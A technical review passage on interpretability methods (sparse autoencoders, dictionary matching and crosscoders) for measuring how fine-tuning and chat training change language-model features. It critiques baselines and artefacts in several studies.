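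The paper concludes that fine-tuning primarily affects a small subset of features, but this overstates the result, since 75% of the change was outside that subset. Any change to the model would also produce some concentration, because features that are often strongly active on mathematics text have more opportunity to change than features that are never active on it. The comparison with raw coordinates does not correct for this, since nearly every coordinate is non-zero on every token. A fairer baseline would be the top 100 features' share of the total change after a random weight change of the same size.

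Zhang and colleagues also zeroed features and tested the model on mathematics. Accuracy dropped rapidly when they zeroed the features that had changed most, but the model kept strong mathematical ability when they zeroed random ones. This shows that the changed features matter for mathematics, although random features are a weak comparison because many of them are probably inactive on mathematics problems. Zeroing equally active features that had changed little would have been a better test.

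In their most interesting experiment on feature survival, they put two worked solutions into the starting model's prompt, without fine-tuning it, and recorded which features changed. Of the 100 features that changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most, whereas two random sets of 100 would share fewer than one on average. The overlap was similar for models they fine-tuned on code (62) and on health dialogues (57). Some of the overlap must arise because features that are active on the task's text are more likely to make both lists. Still, many of the features that fine-tuning changes most also change when the starting model is given examples, which fits feature drift better than the creation of new features.

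They then tried to improve the model using only the predicted features. At each of five layers, they trained a new linear map from the activity of 3,000 features back into the model, leaving all other weights frozen. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 76.9%, about a third of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning, which reached 81.3%. With 3,000 random features, accuracy fell to 74.0%. The experiment shows that the old rules for when these features are active are useful for the new task, but not that their old output directions are enough, because the map could learn new ones.

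Zhang and colleagues and Chopra report different kinds of feature changing, but their methods differ too much for this to show a real disagreement. Zhang and colleagues had a language model sort the 100 features predicted from worked solutions, and it labelled 93% of them mathematical, while only three of Chopra's 20 features for GSM8K at layer 22 in the table above concern reasoning. Zhang and colleagues allowed only three labels (mathematics, code and dialogue) and ranked features by how much they changed on mathematics text, where mathematical features are naturally the active ones. Chopra used seven labels and ranked features by how often an artificial shift switched them.

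### Change from one run to the next

Chopra reports no control that changed the weights or activations by the same amount in random directions, and no run repeated with a different seed. Without either, we can't tell how much of the fall to 0.557 comes from learning MultiNLI and how much any similar disturbance would have caused.

Chen and colleagues ran the second control on a different model, Qwen3-1.7B. They trained it on function calling for 29 steps with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and repeated the training with different seeds. They then ran each version on 500 ordinary text prompts and used frozen SAEs at layers 14 and 22 to list the 10,000 pairs of features, one from each layer, that were most strongly active together. They defined the distance between two models as one minus the Jaccard overlap of their lists.

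The fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model and 0.034 to 0.038 from one another, even though they differed only in the training seed. The distance between two runs was therefore more than half the distance from either run to the base. In Llama 3.1 8B, the fine-tuned models were about 0.045 from the base and 0.022 to 0.026 from one another.

The distance between two runs exaggerates how peculiar each run is, because it includes the peculiarities of both. If those peculiarities affect different pairs of features, each run contributes about 0.018, or roughly 30% of its distance from the base model, and the other 70% is common to all runs. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the effect of supervised fine-tuning as large and reproducible. They do not claim that it changes how the model computes its answers, because their causal tests of this gave inconsistent results.

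If Gemma 3 1B behaves similarly, most of the drift in Chopra's experiment would recur in a second run, but some individual features in the table of switches would not. Training all the weights on 2,000 examples could make the proportion of drift that recurs quite different.

Prompt edits, like fine-tuning, can cause recurring changes in features. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* also selected the features that responded most consistently to a given kind of edit. On new versions of the same edit, those features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random sets drawn from the features that had changed most. Testing such edits on the unchanged Gemma 3 1B would have given Chopra another baseline for the feature cosine.

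Chopra also does not report reconstruction error, although the paper links the falling feature cosine to earlier evidence that frozen SAEs can fail after fine-tuning. Without this measurement, we can't tell whether the old dictionary's features activate differently or the dictionary no longer fits the model's activations. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the frozen SAE reconstructed the base and fine-tuned models' activations equally well, so the first explanation is more likely there. Either explanation remains possible for Gemma 3 1B, and the uncertainty matters most at layer 22, where the feature cosine fell furthest.

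## Matching separately trained dictionaries, and disturbing the feature directions

A frozen SAE can fail on a fine-tuned model that has kept all its features, for instance if fine-tuning has rotated or shifted the whole activation space. Researchers can avoid this by training a separate SAE on each model and looking for features that have a counterpart in the other dictionary. But even two SAEs trained on the same model don't learn the same features.

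### Two autoencoders on one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs had 32,768 features and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights.

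To pair the features up, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity:

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_i \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}\big).$$

They ran the matching once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. The cosine condition is needed because two features can be each other's best available partner in both runs and still not be very similar, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out.

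The similarities had two peaks. Some features had a close counterpart in the other SAE. The algorithm paired the rest, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, with more or less unrelated features. Only 42% of the features were shared. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour instead of a one-to-one partner hardly changed the results.

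The meaning of a match rate between a base model and its chat model depends on this seed baseline. If a base SAE and a chat SAE shared 40% of their features, and two base SAEs shared 42%, fine-tuning might have changed almost nothing. If two base SAEs shared 80%, the same 40% would suggest that fine-tuning had removed or moved about half of the features a second SAE would otherwise have found.

An easily interpreted feature with no match in the base dictionary is not necessarily new, either. One orphan in Pythia was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1, but its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. If the second SAE had come from a chat model, a researcher might have concluded that fine-tuning had erased the feature.

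Training more SAEs on the base model reduces such false alarms only slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. The share of unmatched features fell as they added SAEs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline much better than one that reaches zero.

### What the baseline depends on

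Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap fell as they added features to the dictionary or let more features be active at once, and rose with longer training. The overlap was higher for SAEs trained with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the effect of SAE type on a larger scale. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated how often each feature reappears in another SAE with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. These are some of their results for different types on the same layer:

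| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAE was the most stable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. Longer training made TopK SAEs more stable only up to a point, and about 8% of their features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

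An average feature in the main experiment reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, well above the 42% in Pythia. The two figures don't conflict, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model, studied the residual stream instead of a feedforward layer, trained SAEs with half as many features, and did not require the encoders to agree. A seed baseline from one set-up therefore can't be used for another.

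Changing only the number of active features per token can eliminate nearly all of the overlap between separately trained SAEs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m at each of three such settings. The share of stable features, meaning those with a match in both of the other SAEs, was 64% with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256. At 256, most features never became active, but only about 16% of those that did were stable. A base SAE and a chat SAE therefore need the same size, sparsity and amount of training for a comparison.

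Even a matched baseline may set the expected overlap between base and chat SAEs too high. In all three studies, the SAEs were trained on data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues say probably makes them easier to match. A chat SAE is trained on different activations, and sometimes on different text, so some additional mismatch is likely even if fine-tuning left the model's features intact.

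A match rate that counts every feature equally can understate how much of the model's activity two dictionaries describe in the same way, because the features that fail to recur may do little. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction and found that removing stable features, which do recur, did far more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and responded more to surface patterns such as fragments of words.

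Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable features reflect real structure, which each SAE divides up differently. If several concepts lie in one plane, any two directions that span the plane can describe it, so SAEs trained with different seeds may learn different pairs. In a synthetic test with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane, the SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly, but those in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for the other SAEs' unstable features.

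This is a plausible explanation for many failed matches, though the evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the evidence from the synthetic test. The unstable features in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space. A random vector would have about 60% of its squared length in a subspace of that size, so we should expect some agreement between the subspaces by chance.

Matched stable features seem to be the same feature. Lim and colleagues compared the activity of matched features on the same tokens and found a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. They could also use a single SAE to predict fairly well which features would recur. The best single predictor was a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary, with features in crowded regions recurring more often. Researchers with only one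 SAE per model could use such predictors to decide which missing features to take seriously, though Lim and colleagues tested them only on small models.

### Making dictionaries more stable

Before Paulo and Belrose published their baseline, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs together with a penalty for learning different features, reasoning that a feature found by several SAEs is more likely to be real. In synthetic data with 512 known features, a feature's similarity to its counterpart in another SAE correlated at 0.625 with its similarity to a true feature. But each SAE also had a small cluster of features that matched features in the other SAE without resembling any true feature, so recurrence is good evidence that a feature is real, but not proof.

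Such a penalty would be a poor choice for measuring the effect of fine-tuning, because applying it between a base SAE and a chat SAE would create some of the overlap researchers were trying to measure. Methods that stabilise each SAE separately avoid this problem. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the encoder and decoder being free to vary independently, and reports better agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead proposes a penalty on the weights and tests it with Paulo and Belrose's matching method.

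Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, built a new SAE from the features most likely to recur, and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Doing this separately for the base and chat models would remove many of the false alarms, but would require training several SAEs on each model.

SAEs trained from a shared starting point can also match closely for reasons unrelated to the model. *Aligned Training* argues that archetypal SAEs, which tie their features to typical examples in the data, appear stable because they share an initialisation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind fine-tuned the chat SAEs from the base SAEs. A high match rate within either collection is therefore only weak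 evidence that fine-tuning the model preserved its features.

### The base and instruct versions of Gemma v1 2B

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran two models on the same text and paired each feature in one model's SAE with the feature in the other's whose activity correlated with it most. They then compared the decoder directions using SVCCA and RSA, with pairs of features as the data points instead of the usual tokens. Both measures can compare spaces that are rotated relative to each other, which Lan and colleagues wanted because separately trained models may represent the same relations between features in different coordinates.

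For Gemma v1 2B and its instruction-tuned version, they used SAEs at layer 12 with 16,384 features each:

| Measure | Features paired by activity | Features paired at random |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 0.84 | 0.008 |
| RSA | 0.25 | 0.0004 |

These scores cover only about half of the pairs. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs with an activity correlation below 0.1, pairs whose most active tokens included punctuation, spaces or newlines, and pairs with no top token in common. They also dropped pairs in which several features were matched to the same partner. Filtering out bad pairings is reasonable, since a feature for names and a feature for food could both be active on an exclamation mark, but these filters also select the features most likely to agree.

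In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, for example, filtering raised the SVCCA score between two seeds from 0.73 to 0.94, while filtering out randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. For Gemma, the scores leave out the half of the pairs that the filters removed, and features that fine-tuning had changed would mostly be in that half. The pairing may also be noisy for rare features, because it used only 22,500 tokens. A feature active on one token in 5,000 would fire four or five times.

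Without a seed baseline for Gemma, it is hard to say whether 0.84 is high. Two seeds reached 0.94 in the one-layer model but averaged only 0.376 in Pythia-70m when both SAEs came from the same layer.

The SVCCA score may also describe much less of the dictionary than it appears to. With about 8,000 pairs and 1,000 components from each dictionary, random pairing would score about 0.3, because more components allow more chance agreement. The reported random score of 0.008 fits a single component on each side, where the average chance correlation is about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.009 for 8,000 pairs. The same formula gives 0.05 for 228 pairs and 0.12 for 46, which are the random scores that Lan and colleagues report for groups of that size in the Pythia models. If they did use a single component, the score of 0.84 means that the paired features line up well along one leading direction, but it is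 little evidence about the others.

RSA uses the distances between all pairs of features, and its value of 0.25 is clearly above chance but low. This value probably understates the similarity somewhat, because most directions in a large dictionary are nearly perpendicular. Most distances are therefore almost equal, and small changes can reorder them.

Kissane and colleagues found that frozen SAEs failed completely on this pair of models, though they tested layer 9 and used different SAEs. Both results can hold if fine-tuning moved the features but kept some of their arrangement. A frozen SAE works only if every direction stays where it was, whereas SVCCA and RSA require only that the relations between directions survive, and the filters limit the comparison to the features that are easiest to match.

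Rotation may not be the main change, however. At layer 9, the base SAE's squared error was about 16 times the variance of the chat model's activations. An SAE that returned vectors of normal size around the right mean, but otherwise unrelated to the input, would have an error of only about twice the variance. The larger error suggests that the mean activation changed or that the reconstructions were far too large, in addition to any rotation. A shift in the mean could also make the reconstructions too large, because it would change every feature's score on every token. Lan and colleagues' comparison would not detect such a shift, because the SAE's biases can absorb it without any change in the decoder directions. Subtracting each model's mean activation before applying the frozen SAE would show how much of the failure the shift explains.

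Lan and colleagues also compared Gemma 2 9B with its instruction-tuned version at layers 9, 20 and 31. Their text gives the base model as Gemma 2 2B, but this must be a mistake, because the 2B model has only 26 layers, the paper's model list and results caption both give 9B, and Gemma Scope has chat SAEs for exactly those three layers of the 9B model. About 22% of the pairs remained after filtering. SVCCA scores were higher for layers closer together, while RSA scores were low except between matching layers. This pattern is consistent with the successful transfer of frozen SAEs in Gemma 2 9B, but the common seed in Gemma Scope may have raised the scores.

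### Noise in the directions

Suppose fine-tuning adds to each feature's direction a random vector $s$ times as long. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so the cosine between the old direction and the new one is about

$$\cos(\mathbf{d},\mathbf{d}') \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}} .$$

The table also gives the share of a feature's squared length that a frozen SAE would miss if its encoder still read along the old direction and no other feature made up for the loss:

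| Relative noise $s$ | Cosine | Match at 0.7 | Match at 0.9 | Missed by a frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.97 | yes | yes | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | yes | no | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | yes | no | 36% |
| 1 | 0.71 | yes | no | 50% |
| 1.25 | 0.62 | no | no | 61% |

At the usual threshold of 0.7, matching doesn't fail until the noise is slightly longer than the original direction. This standard is lenient, because every feature could pass it while a frozen SAE missed half of what those features contribute.

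The choice of threshold can change the conclusion considerably. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) matched features between SAEs of different sizes trained on a small model of chemical structures. In the deeper layers, the best matches had an average cosine of about 0.90, but only 55 to 65% of features had a match above 0.9.

In practice, much less noise than the table suggests could break a match, because the two SAEs also differ by seed. If the effects of seed and fine-tuning are independent, their cosines multiply. In Lim and colleagues' experiment on Pythia-70m, the average best match between seeds had a cosine of 0.79. For a feature with that value, fine-tuning only has to lower the cosine to 0.89 for the combined cosine to reach 0.7, since $0.79\times0.89\approx0.70$. That takes noise of about 0.5 instead of 1. A feature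 whose seed cosine is near 0.7 would fail to match after almost any change.

### One rotation for all directions

Noise moves each feature independently, which disrupts the relations between features. Rotating all the directions together preserves those relations, so RSA on Euclidean distances and SVCCA both stay at 1, but matching by cosine can fail completely. If the rotation turns every direction by 45 degrees, every cosine falls to 0.71, and a slightly larger turn puts the whole dictionary below the threshold.

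As an extreme control, Lim and colleagues rotated one of two dictionaries trained on the same model by a random orthogonal matrix, and no pair of features reached a cosine of 0.7. This is expected geometrically, since a random vector's best match among 8,192 directions spread evenly in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m would typically have a cosine of about 0.17. The control confirms that chance alone does not produce matches at 0.7, and that two dictionaries can have no matches even when their features are arranged identically relative to one another.

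There seems to be no published experiment that adds graded noise or partial rotations to an SAE's directions and tracks how matching, reconstruction and feature activity decline together. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) proves a related result for an older method, which finds each sparse code by solving an optimisation problem. Inactive entries in the code stay inactive after a small enough change to the dictionary, provided they were far enough from becoming active. The theorem doesn't directly cover SAEs, which calculate their codes in a single step, but features near the cutoff should also be the first to switch on or off in an SAE.

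Researchers could tell rotation from noise by fitting the best rotation from one dictionary to the other on half of the matched pairs, then checking the cosines on the other half. High cosines would mean that the features had rotated together, and low ones would mean that they had moved separately or been paired wrongly. Lan and colleagues did not report such a test, but their RSA score allows a rough guess. If directions are spread at random, independent noise lowers RSA to about the square of the cosine between matched features, so an RSA of 0.25 would correspond to a cosine of about 0.5 even after the best rotation, below the usual threshold. The true cosine could be quite different, because real dictionaries contain clusters of related features, and seed differences and wrong pairings also lower RSA. But rotation alone would have left RSA close to 1, so it can't account for the whole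 difference between the two Gemma dictionaries.

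## Which features appear only after chat training: crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B

Matching two separately trained dictionaries is unreliable because each SAE divides up the activations in its own way. A crosscoder avoids the matching step because it is a single sparse dictionary trained on both models at once, so each feature has the same entry in the base model and the chat model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the method's original training loss makes many features the base model already had look as if chat training created them.

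### One activation, two directions

The encoder reads both models' activations on the same token and gives each feature $j$ one activation:

$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big).$$

Two decoders then rebuild the two models' activations from the same $f_j$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} .$$

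A feature can therefore have a different direction and length in each model, but it must be active on the same tokens in both. If the two models use a concept on different tokens, the crosscoder needs more than one feature to describe it.

A feature that helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations has no use for a base direction, so training should shrink that direction to nothing. Lindsey and colleagues therefore sorted features by the relative norm, which Minder and colleagues write as

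$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\,\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right).$$

Minder and colleagues call a feature base-only if it scores from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9 to 1. A chat-only feature can therefore still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction, and the two directions of a shared feature can differ in length by up to 20%.

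Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses the concepts behind these few thousand features in a new way. They could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features.

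### False chat-only features

The original crosscoder keeps its code sparse with an L1 penalty, which charges for each feature's activation multiplied by the summed lengths of its two directions:

$$\mu\sum_j f_j\,\big(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big).$$

Because the penalty adds the lengths of the two directions separately, it pushes features to become exclusive to one model. Suppose a feature's chat direction has length 1 and its base direction has length 0.1. Removing the base direction lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead treated the two directions as one long vector, the length would fall only from 1.005 to 1, about a twentieth as much. This pressure helps the crosscoder separate the models' features, but Minder and colleagues show that it can also give a feature a relative norm of 1 when the base model has the feature too.

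In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a base direction that was weak but real. Suppose a feature is active at strength 1, its true contributions are 1.5 to the chat activation and 0.45 to the base activation, and the penalty weight $\mu$ is 1. The loss (squared error plus penalty) for a base direction of length $x$ is then $(0.45-x)^2 + x$, which is lowest at $x=0$. The same loss for the chat direction is lowest at length 1. The feature therefore appears chat-only, and the base model's 0.45 ends up in the reconstruction error.

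In latent decoupling, other features rebuild the concept in the base model. Suppose a concept has the same direction, of length 1, in both models. It is active in both on 80 tokens, in the chat model alone on another 10, and in the base model alone on 10 more. The most accurate description uses three features, one shared, one chat-only and one base-only. But a crosscoder can also use just two, a chat-only feature for the chat model's 90 tokens and a base-only feature for the base model's 90:

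| Description | L1 penalty (with $\mu=1$) | Number of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Three features | $80\cdot2+10+10=180$ | $80+10+10=100$ |
| Two features | $90+90=180$ | $90+90=180$ |

Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly and incur the same penalty, and the misleading one uses fewer dictionary entries. Minder and colleagues therefore also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the highest-scoring activations across a batch of tokens and doesn't penalise the directions' lengths. BatchTopK favours the accurate description, which needs fewer activations. It also doesn't directly push a weak but useful base direction to zero.

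### Checking features with latent scaling

Latent scaling tests whether a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model after all. It rescales the feature's contribution to the chat model until it fits the base model's activations as closely as possible, by least squares. Over tokens $t$, the best scale is

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_t f_{j,t}\;\mathbf{h}_t^{\text{base}}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2\,\sum_t f_{j,t}^2} .$$

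Minder and colleagues do the same for the chat model and divide the base value by the chat value. The ratio is near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has, and near 1 for one that both models have equally. In a simple case where the feature is either on or off, $\beta$ is the strength of the concept in the target activations multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the feature is active.

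To tell the two artefacts apart, Minder and colleagues fit the feature separately to the reconstruction error and to the reconstruction. When they compute the error, they leave the feature out of the reconstruction so that its contribution remains in the error. Complete shrinkage gives a high error ratio, $0.45/1.5=0.3$ in the example above. Latent decoupling gives a high reconstruction ratio, $80/90\approx0.89$ for the chat-only feature in the two-feature description. They call a feature chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. A feature can therefore count as chat-specific even if it is weakly present in the base model. With a base contribution of 0.25 instead of 0.45, the feature in the shrinkage example would have an error ratio of 0.17 and count as chat-specific.

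### How much of the dictionary is shared

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, using web text and chatbot conversations. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token.

| Relative norm | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 53,569 (73%) | 62,373 (85%) |
| Chat-only | 3,176 (4.3%) | 134 (0.2%) |
| Base-only | 1,437 (1.9%) | 5 |
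| Outside these bands | 15,546 (21%) | 11,216 (15%) |

Of the 3,176 apparent chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder, 2,132 had a ratio above 0.6 and were therefore false. This fairly lenient cutoff leaves 1,044 features, about a third. Only 201 had both ratios below 0.4, and 13 had both below 0.2. Of the 134 chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder, one was false.

The L1 artefacts also appeared in other models, including the Llama chat models and Meditron, a medical version of Gemma 2 2B that started from the chat model:

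| Fine-tuned model | L1: chat-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: chat-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
| Meditron (medical) | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |

Here "chat-only" means only in the fine-tuned model, which for Meditron is the medical one.

The set of 134 features is reliable but probably incomplete. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 979 features with both ratios below 0.4, so most of them lay outside the chat-only band. Depending on the measure, features specific to the chat model make up between 0.2% and just over 1% of the dictionary. Minder and colleagues report one crosscoder of each kind for Gemma, so we don't know how much these counts would vary with the random seed.

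The 85% figure for shared features also needs care, because the relative norm compares only the lengths of the decoder vectors. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% of the shared features had directions with a cosine above 0.9 between the two models, so only about half of the whole dictionary had both a similar length and a very similar direction. The two decoders also started training with identical weights, so a rarely active feature could count as shared simply because training had hardly changed it.

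Many of the chat-only features from BatchTopK are easy to interpret. Separate features activate when a user states something false, asks about the model's own feelings, wants a summary, or asks for information the model can't access. Several concern refusal, including one that responds to requests for harmful instructions and another that responds to stereotypes about groups of people. When the researchers strengthened the harmful-instructions feature and asked how to make cheese, the model first refused, citing the complexity and safety of cheese-making, then gave some general information. In the L1 crosscoder, the features most affected by the two artefacts were also the hardest to interpret. This may partly explain why Lindsey and colleagues could not make sense of most model-specific features in Claude.

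### The effect on the chat model's output

Minder and colleagues tested whether these features matter for behaviour by adding the chat contributions of selected features to the base model's activation at layer 13, then running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how far the resulting next-token predictions were from the chat model's own, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The baseline was the divergence with the unaltered base activation, and the test was how much the added features reduced it. They used 512 conversations with answers from the chat model.

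Replacing the base contributions of all features with their chat contributions closed the gap by 59% over whole answers and by 78% over the first nine scored tokens, which exclude the first token of the answer. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders performed almost equally well, so they captured about the same amount of the difference between the models but divided it differently among their features.

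Neither crosscoder captured all of the difference between the base and chat models. Over whole answers, the researchers closed slightly more of the gap by using the chat model's reconstruction error than by using all its features. Early in the answer, the error closed much less of the gap than the features did. The features therefore describe how the chat model opens its answers fairly well, but later in the answer at least as much of the difference is in what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. If chat training created features that are in this error, the counts above leave them out.

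Minder and colleagues next took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, matching the number of chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder, and split them in half by relative norm. Over the first nine tokens, the higher-norm, more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap and the other half only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by relative norm did not identify the important features, so the norm is mostly an artefact there. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead worked nearly as well as BatchTopK.

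The 50% is the effect of all 1,588 features in the upper half, not just the 134 chat-only features, which make up less than a tenth of them. The gap between the 50% and the 6% may also be too large. The paper's formula for this test adds a feature's chat contribution without removing its base contribution. If the researchers followed it exactly, a feature whose base direction is aligned with its chat direction and 60% as long would end up at about 1.6 times its intended strength. Such features are concentrated in the lower half. A cleaner comparison would remove the base contributions and match the two halves for total activation.

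About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. These tokens are important, since using the chat model's activations only there, and the base model's everywhere else, did as well as or slightly better than adding the most chat-specific half of the features. Pretraining does little to teach a base model what these markers mean, so some chat-only features may reflect the new format more than new concepts. Kissane and colleagues had earlier trained an L1 crosscoder on the same layer without Gemma's template, and only 1.6% of its features were chat-only. Minder and colleagues think the missing template and the smaller dictionary of 16,384 features may explain this low share.

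### New features and old features in new places

Minder and colleagues state that their method can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old one that differs only in when it activates. This is a serious limit for studying which features survive, because the feature drift hypothesis predicts that most changes are in when old features activate.

Latent scaling doesn't help, because it uses only tokens where the chat-only feature is active. Suppose the base model uses a direction for characters in novels who refuse a request, and the chat model uses the same direction for harmful instructions from a user. On the harmful instructions, the base model's activations don't contain the direction. Both ratios are then near zero, so the feature appears chat-specific even though the base model already uses its direction elsewhere.

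The L1 crosscoder contains some apparent cases of this. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts, some almost exclusively. The two models evidently represent these concepts in much the same way but use them on different text. The other pairs overlapped more, as expected from latent decoupling.

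Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. They generated synthetic activations for two models that shared all their features, but the features were not always active in both models at the same time. The crosscoder classified features that were seldom active in both at once as exclusive, in similar numbers for each model. This might explain why Anthropic's crosscoders had found almost equal numbers of exclusive features in base and fine-tuned models, although Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider the question unsettled.

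The refusal features in Gemma 2 2B illustrate the ambiguity. Galichin and colleagues rebuilt about a quarter of the chat model's refusal direction from features of a base-model SAE two layers later, and concluded that safety training had reused old features. In the same model, Minder and colleagues' refusal features pass the test for being chat-specific. Both results can be right, since a reused feature would also pass that test. Comparing the chat-only directions with those in several base-model SAEs would help, because a close match would show that the base model already had the direction. The lack of a match would be inconclusive, since even two SAEs trained on the same model often learn different features.

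### The bias towards shared features

Crosscoders can also miss new features. A dictionary has a limited number of entries, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in two models. In an L1 crosscoder it also incurs twice the penalty, but its net benefit still doubles as long as the reduction in error outweighs the penalty. An exclusive feature has to be active more often to get a place in the dictionary, and may end up combining several unrelated concepts. In their synthetic data, exclusive features became unusually active when the dictionary had about as many entries as there were true features, but not when it had many more.

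BatchTopK has a similar bias toward shared features. Minder and colleagues give the example of a feature that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. It is selected over a chat-only feature that lowers the loss by 1.0 in the chat model. They tried to remove the bias by selecting features for each model separately. This produced more chat-only features but also more latent decoupling, and it did not increase the number of features that were actually chat-specific.

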